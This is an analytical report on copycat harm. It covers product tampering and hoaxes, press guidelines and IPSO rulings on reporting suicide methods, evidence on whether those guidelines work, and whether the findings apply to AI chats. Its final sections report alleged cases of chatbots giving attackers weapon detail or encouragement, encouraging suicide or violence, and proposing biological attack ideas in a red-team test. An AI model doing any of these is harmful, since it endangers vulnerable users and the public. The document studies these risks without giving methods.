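David Lance, a security manager at the food company Heinz, described the types of tampering offence in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* (1988). Some offenders contaminate a product that strangers will buy. Others contaminate something in their own home and pretend to be victims, or report a contamination that never happened. Still others only threaten to tamper, often to extort money. After the Chicago murders, for example, a man demanded $1 million from Tylenol's manufacturer to stop the killings. A court convicted him of extortion, but nobody proved that he had any part in the murders.

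Lance writes that almost every threat to tamper with a product is a hoax, and repeats a saying among investigators that "callers don't kill and killers don't call". Yet a company has to treat each threat as real until it knows otherwise. One man tampered with a drug company's products, hoping to profit from a fall in its share price, and the resulting withdrawal cost the company more than $40 million.

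No published count clearly divides the reports among these categories. In 1986, the FBI investigated just over 300 of the nearly 1,700 cases for criminal conduct, which suggests that most of the rest were mistakes, such as an illness wrongly blamed on food or a seal damaged at the factory. Some of the 166 confirmed cases may also have been staged, since a product contaminated at home can look much like one contaminated in a shop. Wilson and Kilbane write in *Criminal Poisoning and Product Tampering* that "malicious contamination" covers several crimes that researchers have rarely studied.

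### The later deaths

The copycats had killed nobody by early November 1982, although one man nearly died. Further deaths came years later. According to the FBI bulletin, poisoned medicines and food killed 12 people between 1982 and early 1988, apparently including the seven in Chicago. Two more people died in 1991, bringing the total to at least 14.

Five of the later victims had taken capsules, three in 1986 and two in 1991. Only one of their deaths closely resembled the Chicago murders. The victim seems to have been chosen at random, and the police never identified the killer. The other four died in two Washington state cases in which the offender wanted to kill a spouse and used the fear of a random poisoner as cover. In 1986, a woman killed her husband and a stranger. In 1991, a man killed two strangers, but his wife survived.

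These two offenders already had a motive for murder, so the Chicago murders probably influenced their choice of method rather than their decision to kill. That influence still led to more deaths, since at most two people would have died instead of four if each offender had tried to kill only the spouse in some other way. This assumes that both got the idea from Chicago or from a case that Chicago inspired, which is plausible but unproven. The deaths came more than three years after Chicago in one case and more than eight in the other, so a study of the weeks after the Chicago murders would have missed all of them.

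A death from tampering is counted only if somebody recognises it as a poisoning. This limits deaths as a measure, even though they do not depend, as complaints do, on how carefully shoppers inspect their purchases. The death certificate of the husband who died in 1986 gave a lung disease as the cause, and investigators discovered the truth only after the stranger's death had made the news. Similar deaths before 1982 could have been recorded as natural, which would make the later ones look more like a new trend than they were.

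### Imitating the complaint

In June 1993, an 82-year-old man in Washington state reported finding a syringe in a can of Pepsi. A second report came from the same state two days later. Within about a week of the first, Time reported more than 50 complaints in 23 states. The FDA had received 230 tampering reports of all kinds in all of 1992, or between four and five a week.

The manufacturing process made these complaints very hard to believe. Each can was upright and open for less than a second before Pepsi's high-speed lines filled and sealed it, and some of the suspect cans came from plants far apart and had been made six months apart. Neither the company's inspectors nor the FDA's had found a syringe in any can they opened themselves. By the end of the week the police had arrested more than a dozen people for false reports, including two filmed by shop cameras. There was probably no tampering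 to imitate, so the people who complained were imitating other complaints.

The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, had expected this. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Pepsi Plans No Recall of Drinks as Reports of Syringes Spread*) that wide publicity for one complaint always brings more, and that many of the later ones prove false. For example, the Los Angeles Times reported that one report in the 1984 biscuit scare led to about 500 more within weeks, and that the FDA confirmed none of them. (That number is hard to reconcile with the 200 monthly reports in *Product Tampering*, so both are best treated as rough.) The baby-food scare of 1986 produced hundreds of reports, but the FDA inspected tens of thousands of jars and found only specks of glass the size of sand grains, in nine of them.

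Australia's strawberry scare of 2018 is harder to interpret. Reports of needles in the fruit spread across the country, and prosecutors charged a former farm supervisor with starting the scare. SBS's *'Vindicated': Charges dropped against woman accused of strawberry needle contamination* (2021) reported that they dropped every charge in July 2021, so no court has established who began it. Investigators also lacked the physical check that the sealed cans had provided, because a strawberry can look the same whether a stranger or the person reporting it put the needle in. The case shows how hard it is to separate crimes from hoaxes in a wave of reports, but it doesn't show how common each was.

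False complaints are a separate copycat effect. They do less harm than poisonings but are far easier to make, because almost anyone can file a false report or make a threat, even about an attack that would be impossible to carry out. A new attack idea can therefore do some damage through people who would never attempt the attack, and a count of completed attacks won't include that damage.

### Published advice on tampering

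Ideas for tampering came from manuals as well as news stories. Dietz (1988), in *Dangerous Information*, reviewed 18 publications that recommended product tampering and other kinds of poisoning for revenge, murder or other crimes. Criminals later used several of the recommended techniques. Dietz discussed whether the authors and publishers might be liable, and suggested that shops consider whether to sell magazines that advertised such manuals. He also advised manufacturers to test how the recommended contaminants would affect their products.

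The order of events is consistent with the offenders having learned from the manuals, but does not prove that they did. An offender could have thought of a simple technique alone or learned of it from the news. Stronger evidence would be a record of what the offenders had read, or a comparison of how often the techniques appeared in crimes before and after publication. The manuals also combined ideas with practical advice, so even if a link were proven, it would be unclear whether the ideas or the advice mattered.

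Dietz's paper had to describe tampering techniques in detail to be useful. He published it in a forensic science journal, where investigators could learn what to look for and the information was less likely to reach people intending to tamper with products than in a newspaper.

### Packaging and the law

About five weeks after the deaths, the FDA issued a rule to make any repeat of the crime easier to notice. It required most medicines sold without a prescription to come in packages that would visibly show if anyone had opened them. Time reported estimates that this would cost the industry $20 million to $30 million a year and add one to ten cents to the price of a product.

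The FDA spent 16 years correcting weaknesses in the rule. After the deaths in 1986, it required extra protection for capsules. The product that caused the 1991 deaths met that standard, and the signs of tampering were "both numerous and conspicuous", but the victims took the capsules anyway. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) then required manufacturers to seal every capsule of the vulnerable type. It also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", because no package is tamper-proof and the protection works only if buyers look for damage.

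Congress acted against both tampering and hoaxes when it passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in October 1983. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* explains that the Act was a response to the Chicago deaths. Under the U.S. Code's *Tampering with consumer products*, tampering that causes a death can bring a life sentence. A person who knowingly makes a false report of dangerous contamination, or a credible threat to tamper, can go to prison for up to five years. A person who makes a false report by honest mistake commits no offence.

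The effect of either measure is difficult to judge. The FDA states that the 1982 rule significantly reduced the risk, but it also had no comparison group. Annual reports in the table peaked three years after the Act. By 1992, reports had fallen by 87% from that peak and confirmed cases by 71%. Better packaging and the threat of prison may have contributed, but so may a lack of dramatic news. Church's *Copycats Are on the Prowl* quoted a psychologist who predicted in 1982 that the first wave would fade because copycat tampering would become too common to be exciting.

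Even so, tamper-resistant packaging has an advantage over secrecy because it also protects against people who already know about tampering. It took a public crime to bring about that protection, and publicity also had more immediate benefits. Two weeks after the first deaths, a woman who had bought poisoned Tylenol before the warnings handed the bottle to the police. If the authorities had kept quiet to avoid copycats, she might have taken the capsules.

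Officials therefore had to warn people without encouraging imitators. Lance advised investigators to avoid press attention until they knew the facts, and shops to remove suspect products quietly. He worked for a food manufacturer, which would also lose sales from a public scare, but the many false complaints support part of his advice. In 1998, when many people asked the FDA for a campaign to educate consumers, it agreed that consumers needed to know more but warned that a badly designed campaign could stimulate tampering. It planned messages about protective packaging, the need to check it and the general safety of medicines, none of which required describing how anyone had tampered with a product.

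## What reporting guidelines say about new methods, and whether they work

Journalists reporting a suicide have a harder task than officials warning about tampering, because readers expect to learn how the person died. Press guidelines advise journalists to leave out most details of the method, and some give separate advice on little-known methods.

### Extra care with unfamiliar methods

The World Health Organization wrote its current guidelines, *Preventing suicide* (2023), with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The guidelines advise journalists not to describe the method in any report of a suicide. They also ask for caution when a method is "rare or unusual", because it can make a death seem more newsworthy and a report may lead other people to try it. They say an editor who mentions a method anyway should do so only once, in the middle of the story and in the most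 general terms possible.

The advice on unusual methods makes no difference to an editor who never mentions methods, but it matters to one who is considering an exception. Editors are most tempted to make an exception when a method is unfamiliar, which is also when u in the formula for added harm, the share of people who didn't already have the idea, is highest.

Many British newspapers have agreed to a binding rule, whereas WHO can only advise. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces the Editors' Code of Practice, and Clause 5 requires journalists to avoid "excessive detail of the method used". The clause also protects their right to report legal proceedings, and editors can claim an exception if they show that publication was in the public interest. According to *The Editors' Codebook*, by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, the rule dates from 2006 and became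 a separate clause in 2016.

IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* (2023) defines a novel method as one that people have not seen before and that could inspire imitation. IPSO also asks for particular care with any "relatively unusual" method, because a report could make more people aware of it. This broader description fits the evidence better, since the method that spread in Taiwan was already known in Hong Kong. IPSO lists the Taiwanese newspaper study among its evidence.

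### Where IPSO has drawn the line

In 2018, two local newspapers reported the same inquest into a woman's death by a little-known method. Her sister-in-law, Kate Dayman, complained to IPSO about both. Both newspapers had named the substance. The Northampton Chronicle & Echo had also printed the quantity, what the woman mixed it with, its price, where she bought it and how much would be lethal. The Gloucestershire Echo had given its concentration in her blood, but not how much a person would need or how to obtain or take it.

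IPSO upheld only the complaint against the Northampton paper. It ruled that the article gave enough detail to help somebody copy the act (Walker, 2018, *Northampton Chronicle and Echo rapped by IPSO over 'excessive detail'*). It found this especially concerning because the method was unusual and the article might make more people aware of it. The newspaper accepted that it had broken the rule, and had to publish the ruling and keep it among the top five stories on its homepage for 24 hours.

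In 2020, Jane Coates complained that the Bucks Free Press had named the substance in its report of the inquest into her 17-year-old son's death. She argued that the name alone was excessive detail of an emerging method. According to HoldtheFrontPage's *IPSO backs weekly over naming of toxic substance used in suicide*, the newspaper responded that the official cause of death included the name and that the article left out the quantity and concentration. IPSO found no breach because the article did not explain how much of the substance a person would need, or how to prepare, obtain or take it.

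The table adds a complaint about The Forester, which had reported a death by a familiar method.

| Ruling | Unusual method? | What the article included | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayman v Northampton Chronicle & Echo | Yes | Name of the substance, quantities, preparation, price and source | Yes |
| Dayman v Gloucestershire Echo | Yes | Name of the substance and its concentration in the blood | No |
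| Coates v bucksfreepress.co.uk | Yes | Name of the substance | No |
| Jones v The Forester | No | One specific detail of the means | Yes |

An unusual method was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach. It made IPSO take the Northampton article more seriously, but the decisions depended on practical detail. This fits poorly with IPSO's concern about awareness, since readers of the Gloucestershire Echo and the Bucks Free Press also learned that the method existed. In the formula, IPSO worries about u but mostly regulates c, the chance that a person who adopts an idea can carry it out. WHO's advice is stricter, because it discourages journalists from giving even the nature of a substance.

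A newspaper cannot comply just by removing the most dangerous detail. *Reporting Suicide* (Speller, 2009) describes a case in which a local paper left out how a young woman had prepared a substance, believing that nothing else in the article could help an imitator. The Press Complaints Commission, which handled such complaints before IPSO, still found a breach because the remaining details together might have been enough to help one.

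Restraint by one newspaper also has limited reach. Coates said that another website had apparently picked up the information and glamorised her son's death. IPSO replied that it could not rule on other websites.

### Open inquests and public warnings

IPSO tolerates naming a method partly because of the principle of open justice. Coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland hold public inquests into sudden or unnatural deaths, and IPSO treats what people say there as already in the public domain. A newspaper can report an inquest even if the family objects. Its report may end rumours about a death or expose a danger that could kill others. In its guidance on deaths and inquests, IPSO (2024) also defends reporting on fatal accidents in public places, although it often distresses families.

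Some reports make little sense without the method. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes an inquest in which one physical detail convinced the coroner that a man had intended to die, although his family disagreed. IPSO allowed the newspaper to print the detail because it explained the verdict. In another case, IPSO accepted details that showed why there was a question about whether somebody else was involved. Without these details, readers could not have judged whether the coroner's conclusion was reasonable.

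But reporting information can still carry a risk of imitation even if it came out in open court. Few people attend an inquest, while a newspaper may reach thousands who would never have heard the evidence. WHO advises journalists not to quote suicide notes, even when the text is already public, because an article reaches a different audience. Open justice is a good reason to report an inquest and its conclusion, but a weaker reason to print every detail.

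Warnings raise a similar problem. The Northampton paper told IPSO that its staff had first thought the details would warn others. A warning about a dangerous product has to name it. The name could help a parent or a shopkeeper prevent a death, but a person at risk also learns about the method from it. Quantities and preparation are easier to leave out, because most people can avoid or remove a product without knowing them.

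Officials can also warn hospitals and shops directly. This would reach many of the people who can restrict access to the means, and it would attract less publicity. Thomas and colleagues recommend that health authorities monitor deaths for emerging methods so that they can intervene before a method spreads. Direct warnings work only if the authorities notice the problem and act, and press reports are one way the public can find out when they have not.

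### Mass shootings

Guidelines for mass shootings take nearly the opposite approach. Under them, journalists should withhold the attacker's identity but may describe the attack. In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2017), the criminologists Lankford and Madfis proposed that news organisations stop publishing the names and faces of past and present attackers, except while a suspect is on the run, and report the rest "in as much detail as desired".

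Their main reason is that some attackers want to be famous. Lankford had documented 24 who clearly did, and found that fame-seekers killed and wounded more than twice as many people on average as other attackers. Publicity may therefore reward attackers, make them role models and encourage others to kill more people. The real difference in victims is probably smaller, because investigators and journalists look most closely at the deadliest attackers and are more likely to find evidence that they wanted fame.

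Lankford and Madfis would keep the other details in news stories because relatives and friends, who have prevented attacks by reporting what they noticed, learn from those stories which signs to look for. Researchers also rely on press reports. In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, Lankford said journalists could identify an attacker by the year and place of the attack and still tell the whole story.

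Journalists have shown that they can cover an attack without naming the attacker. After a school shooting in Canada in 2016, police could not disclose the 17-year-old attacker's identity because of his age, but newspapers still reconstructed the events minute by minute. Sports broadcasters already refuse to show fans who run onto the field, to avoid encouraging others. But Lankford and Madfis do not estimate how many attacks their policy would prevent, and they expect some names to leak online anyway. WHO also recommends giving attackers less attention, but acknowledges that there is less research on imitation of mass killings than of suicide.

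Wasserman (2022), in *Name the mass shooters, run photos of their victims*, argues that this restraint does more harm than good. He begins by naming 12 mass killers and guesses that his readers will recognise one or two. If he is right, coverage rarely brings lasting fame, but the hope of fame could still motivate a future attacker.

The policy suits mass shootings, where imitators mainly copy a role. It would suit a new form of attack less well, because imitators may copy the method instead, as many vehicle attackers seem to have done. A newspaper that withheld the attacker's name but described a new technique in full would follow all four of Lankford and Madfis's guidelines and could still give other attackers the idea.

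### Vienna and the Austrian guidelines

The best-known evidence that guidelines save lives comes from Vienna, where suicides in one public setting rose from 1984 while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and campaigned to change the coverage. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that suicides and attempts in that setting fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year, and stayed low. A scoping review of suicide prevention research puts the numbers at 19 in the first half and 3 in the second.

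Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. If each of the 22 acts had been equally likely to fall in either half of the year, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The numbers might have fallen somewhat without the association's campaign, because it acted when they were unusually high, but a return to normal doesn't easily explain why they stayed about 75% lower for five years.

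It is less certain that the change in coverage caused the fall. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck reported a marked change in the newspapers but did not systematically count and classify articles. An earlier analysis of the same events found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other study of press guidance at a single location, so there is no comparable result to check this one against.

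A later interrupted time-series analysis for the whole of Austria estimated that the guidelines led to 81 fewer suicides a year, with a confidence interval from 13 to 149. The fall was greatest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This pattern is better evidence than the national total, because a general improvement in the economy or mental health care would not obviously follow newspaper circulation, though those regions may still have differed in other ways.

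### Training journalists in Germany

In *News for life* (2023), Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr tried to repeat the Austrian experiment with better measurements. In 2019, they invited 63 German newsrooms to take a short online course on reporting suicide, and 22 accepted. They classified 4,015 articles published before and after the training. About half mentioned the method or the location, and only 3% told the story of somebody who had overcome a crisis.

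Across all 63 newsrooms, the number of articles mentioning a method or location fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But the main analysis found no significant difference between newsrooms that took the training and those that declined it. Something else, such as fewer prominent deaths, may have reduced the coverage everywhere.

Arendt and colleagues then looked at days with an exceptionally large number of these articles. The newsrooms that took the course had four such days before it and four after, while the others went from nine to 15. Arendt and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but used a test for matched pairs, and these days were not paired. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for unmatched counts, chance would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three. The finding is very weak evidence that the course prevented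 bursts of harmful coverage.

They also compared the five German states where local newsrooms took part with the other 11, and estimated that the course prevented 17 suicides in a year. A second analysis in the same paper found that the monthly gap between the two groups widened by 32 suicides, or about 386 a year. A short course for 22 newsrooms could hardly have prevented so many deaths, and the pandemic began just before the study ended. Because the two analyses of the same data gave such different results, neither gives a reliable estimate of lives saved.

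### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries and regions. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting before and after the release of guidelines, and three measured suicides. The table shows some of the results. A ratio above 1 means more articles followed the advice, except in the last row, where a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

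| Outcome | Studies | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article leaves out the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Article gives accurate facts about suicide | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Article avoids blaming a single cause | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Article leaves out the location | 7 | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| Article tells readers where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
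| Suicides | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.11 |

If 50 of every 100 articles left out the method before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 means that about 67 did so afterwards. That is a useful improvement, although a third of articles would still mention the method. The studies didn't include newspapers without guidelines for comparison, so part of the change may reflect a general shift in journalism. Arendt and colleagues also describe an American study in which sensational headlines became less common for a time, then returned to their earlier level.

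The central estimate for suicides is a 3% fall, but the data are consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Even good guidelines would probably have an effect too small to detect with this much uncertainty. If news reports caused 5% of suicides and guidelines prevented a third of those deaths, total suicides would fall by only 1.7%. The result is therefore very weak evidence that guidelines work and no evidence that they fail.

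Real differences rather than chance accounted for 98.6% of the variation between the three studies, so their average is a poor estimate of the effect in any one country. The Austrian study found the largest fall. The other two covered Canadian guidelines from 2009 and 2018, which some journalists there had opposed. Scotti Requena and colleagues suspect that guidelines work better when journalists help to write them and receive training, but the data on such efforts were too uneven across the studies to test this.

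The long periods the studies cover are another problem. The Austrian study compared the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after, and many things besides newspaper coverage can change a country's suicide rate over that time. The most recent Canadian study compared 2010–2018 with 2019–2021, which included the pandemic.

The effect of guidelines is usually harder to measure than the effect of a single event, because guidelines succeed when an increase in suicides does not happen. WHO describes one such event, the release of a song named after the phone number of an American crisis line. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 5.5% fewer suicides than expected.

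Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm and may help. This is reasonable, but it rests more on the evidence about imitation than on the three studies of suicides, which cannot rule out a small rise. It also leaves out what the public loses when newspapers report less. Several of the researchers evaluated guidelines in earlier studies, and two of them led the writing of editions of WHO's guidelines, so evaluations by outsiders would be valuable.

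Better measurement would also help. Researchers have developed two validated instruments for scoring articles, PRINTQUAL and the Risk of Imitative Suicide Scale, but none of the 15 studies reported using either. In most of them, researchers judged for themselves whether an article followed each piece of advice. Some of these judgements are harder to make consistently than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between coders in the German study was 0.93 on whether an article mentioned the method, but 0.74 on whether it described somebody overcoming a crisis. Researchers could use similar instruments to score an AI assistant's answers.

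The meta-analysis has no separate outcome for the advice on new methods. A newspaper that mentions a familiar method counts the same as one that introduces a new method, although the second could do far more harm. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee reports that British newspapers have willingly limited the detail they print about novel methods, but gives no figures for how often they did so or what followed. The closest thing to a test is still the 1994 Taiwanese case, in which the quoted headlines happened to leave out a new method and it did not spread.

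## Whether findings about news coverage apply to a private chat with an AI

Press guidelines are meant for editors whose stories reach thousands of strangers, while an AI assistant answers one person at a time, usually about something that person brought up. The last column of the table shows how each difference is likely to affect imitation after a chat.

| Feature | News report | Private chat | Likely effect on imitation |
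|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Thousands or millions of people | One person, although others may get similar answers | Weaker for each answer, but perhaps not in total |
| Who is there | Mostly people who would never imitate the act | Somebody who chose the subject | Stronger for each person |
| Real act | Yes | Often none | Weaker |
| Fame | Often a celebrity or a notorious attacker | Nobody, unless the user asks about someone | Weaker |
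| Repetition | The same story in many outlets for days | The same subject for weeks or months, if the user returns to it | Could be either |
| Follow-up questions | None | As many as the user likes | Stronger if the answers add detail or approval, weaker if they lead to help |

N in the formula for added harm counts only people with intent, so a chat's small audience doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Suppose ten of a newspaper's million readers intend harm, and so do ten of the thousand people who ask an assistant about ways to attack a crowd. N is ten in both cases. The ten using the assistant are also looking for a method at that moment, so they may be more likely than the ten readers to adopt one.

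The absence of a famous person should make imitation less likely, since the clearest rises in suicides followed celebrities' deaths. But users can bring in a famous person themselves. *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes Character.AI chatbots that imitate real murderers and school shooters, and reports that thousands of people have talked to them. Allen suspects that many of these users are just curious and sees no reason to think that the chats generally lead to violence, but also cites an extremism researcher who says that would-be attackers have created and talked to chatbots based on the Columbine attackers.

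Repeated news coverage can make an act seem common. A private chat cannot do this in the same way, but it can keep a person on one subject for a long time. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months, according to the American magazine Mother Jones (2026). Allen also points out that a film is the same for every viewer, while a chatbot adapts its replies to the user. A disturbed viewer has to imagine that a film contains a personal message, whereas a chatbot may directly confirm that delusion.

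A chat can be more dangerous than an article because the user can ask follow-up questions. A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT for maintenance advice on a common rifle while hinting at a worrying purpose, and received detailed tips and encouragement. But a chat can also reveal that somebody is in danger, which a newspaper cannot learn about its readers. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Each conversation in which she mentioned those thoughts was a chance to direct her to help.

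### An idea with no attacker behind it

The most important difference is that contagion studies measure the effects of reports about acts that happened. Such a report shows that somebody was willing to carry out the act and, often, that it worked. A user who hears about Method A from an assistant has no attacker to identify with and no proof that the method works. The chance that somebody adopts an idea without a reported attack behind it (*a* in the formula) is therefore probably well below the chance after a news report. The failed hijackings and the 2010 magazine article on vehicle attacks also suggest this.

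Some chats are closer to news reports because they describe earlier attackers, whom the user may identify with. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that a lawsuit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, claims ChatGPT described precedents from "other historical acts of violence". An assistant might also tell a user that an untried idea would work. This is weaker evidence than a successful attack, but a user who trusts the assistant may accept it.

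The lack of an example also protects people only until the first attack. If one user carried out Method A, newspapers would report it, and everybody else would then have both an attacker and a demonstration. Even a very small a could therefore matter, because a single adopter might start ordinary contagion, though the Taiwanese case of 1994 showed that this does not always happen.

### One model, many users

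Mother Jones cites OpenAI's figures of more than 800 million ChatGPT users and 2.5 billion queries a day. If the model gave similar answers to everyone who asked about attacks, a single idea could reach as many people as a news story, though more slowly.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar such answers are. They asked each of more than 70 language models the same 100 open-ended questions 50 times, basing the questions on real users' queries. They then scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They also found that 15.2% of about 26,000 open-ended queries asked for brainstorming or ideas.

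These scores exaggerate how similar the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study compared the models with people, who may also give similar answers.

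Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test by identifying the idea in each answer. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. There were 37 different comparisons, and the next most common appeared in 18.4% of answers (some answers gave several). Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. When they asked for something more original, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify, across all 12 subjects, fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective wordings.

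Neither study included prompts for attack ideas, but an invented example shows the possible scale. Suppose users ask ChatGPT how somebody might attack a crowd in one of every ten million queries, or 250 times a day. If each query came from a different person and 80% of the answers contained the same idea, about 73,000 people would receive it in a year. Most would be novelists, students and others with no bad intentions, but if 1% intended harm, N would be 730.

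The same number of people would have received a new idea if the answers had varied. The sameness of the answers matters because all 730 people would have the same method in mind when the first attack made the news, and because one flaw in a model could affect all of them. It also makes the flaw easier to correct, since a developer can change the answer for all later users, whereas a press regulator has to deal with newspapers one at a time.

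The metaphor test is also somewhat reassuring. The models converged on comparing time to a river, a cliché because people have made the comparison since antiquity. If they do the same with attacks, their most common answer will be a method that nearly everyone who intends an attack already knows, and u, the share who lacked the idea, will be low. The exception is an idea that is routine in specialist writing but unknown to the public, which a model could give as its obvious answer.

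Researchers would struggle to detect copycat effects from private chats. They can compare attacks in the weeks before and after a news story, but a chatbot's answers have no single publication date. The nearest equivalent is the release of a new model, but several companies may release models within weeks of one another. Attackers who got the same idea from separate chats would also look unconnected unless police examined their chats.

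### What chatbots supplied before known attacks

An attacker's use of a chatbot does not show that the chatbot contributed to the attack. About a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, so some attackers would have used it even if it had no effect on them. A more informative question is whether the chatbot supplied the idea, practical detail or encouragement.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company closed her account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent" risk. She then opened a second account. OpenAI says it would refer such an account to the police under its revised rules. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*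 (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that the company's public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to warn the police.

Other claims concern ChatGPT's answers. One lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, alleges that the attacker used her second account to plan shootings and to receive "pseudo-therapy". According to Michigan Public (2026), seven other suits allege that ChatGPT did not challenge her or direct her to real-world help. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, also reports an allegation that it joined in violent fantasies. All of these claims are unproven. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that a magazine's account of the conversations did not disclose its sources.

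If the claims are true, ChatGPT gave the attacker detail and encouragement, but nothing in the claims suggests that it gave her the idea. She was already describing gun violence when OpenAI's system flagged her, and school shootings have been widely known for decades. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts and contact with the police, so it is hard to tell how much difference the chats made.

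The record is clearer for the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. A local television station obtained the suspect's chat logs from a state's attorney's office. They show that he asked when a campus building would be busiest and, about three minutes before the shooting, how to operate his weapon. ChatGPT answered the question about the weapon and offered to tailor its advice to a different model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot also gave advice on ammunition. The reported exchanges all concerned practical details of an attack that the suspect had apparently already decided to carry out.

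The table includes four other cases described by Mother Jones.

| Case | Idea | Detail | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January 2025 | None reported | Reported | None reported |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | None reported | In chat logs | None reported |
| School stabbing in Finland, May 2025 | None reported | Reported | None reported |
| Killing in Connecticut, August 2025 | None reported | None reported | Alleged |
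| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | None reported | Alleged | Alleged |
| Florida man's "missions", lawsuit of March 2026 | Alleged | None reported | Alleged |

In the Las Vegas case, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information already public online, along with warnings. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she had tried to poison him.

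Only the last case includes a claim that a chatbot supplied the idea. The lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a man on delusional missions, including one in which he was armed and close to carrying out a mass killing. No attack took place, but he later died by suicide, which Gemini encouraged, according to the suit. Google replied that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect. Allen mentions a similar lawsuit from 2024, which claims that a Character.AI chatbot suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly supplied the idea of using violence, which would be triggering in Surette's sense. Neither account describes a new method.

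So far, detail and encouragement appear to be more common problems than new ideas. Lawyers suing an AI company have a strong reason to claim that its chatbot thought of the attack, but in most of these cases they have not. The sample is small, though, and most chats are private. One expert in threat assessment, the work of judging whether somebody is likely to become violent, described half a dozen further cases to Mother Jones, most involving workplaces. The expert also said that technical answers can give insecure people "a feeling of power". An answer that raises c, the chance that somebody can carry out an attack, may therefore also make that person more willing to try.

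### Ideas that a scientist had not asked for

The clearest report of a chatbot offering new attack ideas comes from a safety test. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the chatbot described a biological attack and answered questions Relman "hadn't thought to ask". He asked the newspaper to withhold the specifics because he feared they could inspire an attack. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

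The chatbot went beyond Relman's questions, although he had raised the subject himself as part of the test rather than asking about something harmless. He is an expert who had advised the US government on biological threats, so any parts of the plan that were new to him would probably have been new to most people who intend to carry out an attack.

Scientists shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper, which showed them to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the more practical chats could help skilled biologists develop and refine a plan. Bostrom thought a bare idea might be enough for such people. The conversations can't show how often a model offers such ideas, because the scientists were looking for dangerous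 answers and chose which ones to share.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not give enough detail for somebody to cause harm. This argument is reasonable when the user is a novice. The New York Times cites research in which chatbots helped novices with some laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful with the complex tasks needed to make a virus. The argument is weaker for specialists, who may already have the skills and lack only the idea.

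Google also said some of the information was already public, but it could still have been new to people who might misuse it. The article also describes a doctor in India whom police accused of plotting an attack with a toxin. A lead investigator said the doctor had asked AI tools for advice on his preparations. He apparently already had a plan, so his case resembles most of those in the table.

### What prosecutors asked for in December 2026

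Legal pressure on AI companies grew quickly in 2026. Before the latest Tumbler Ridge suits in September, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*).

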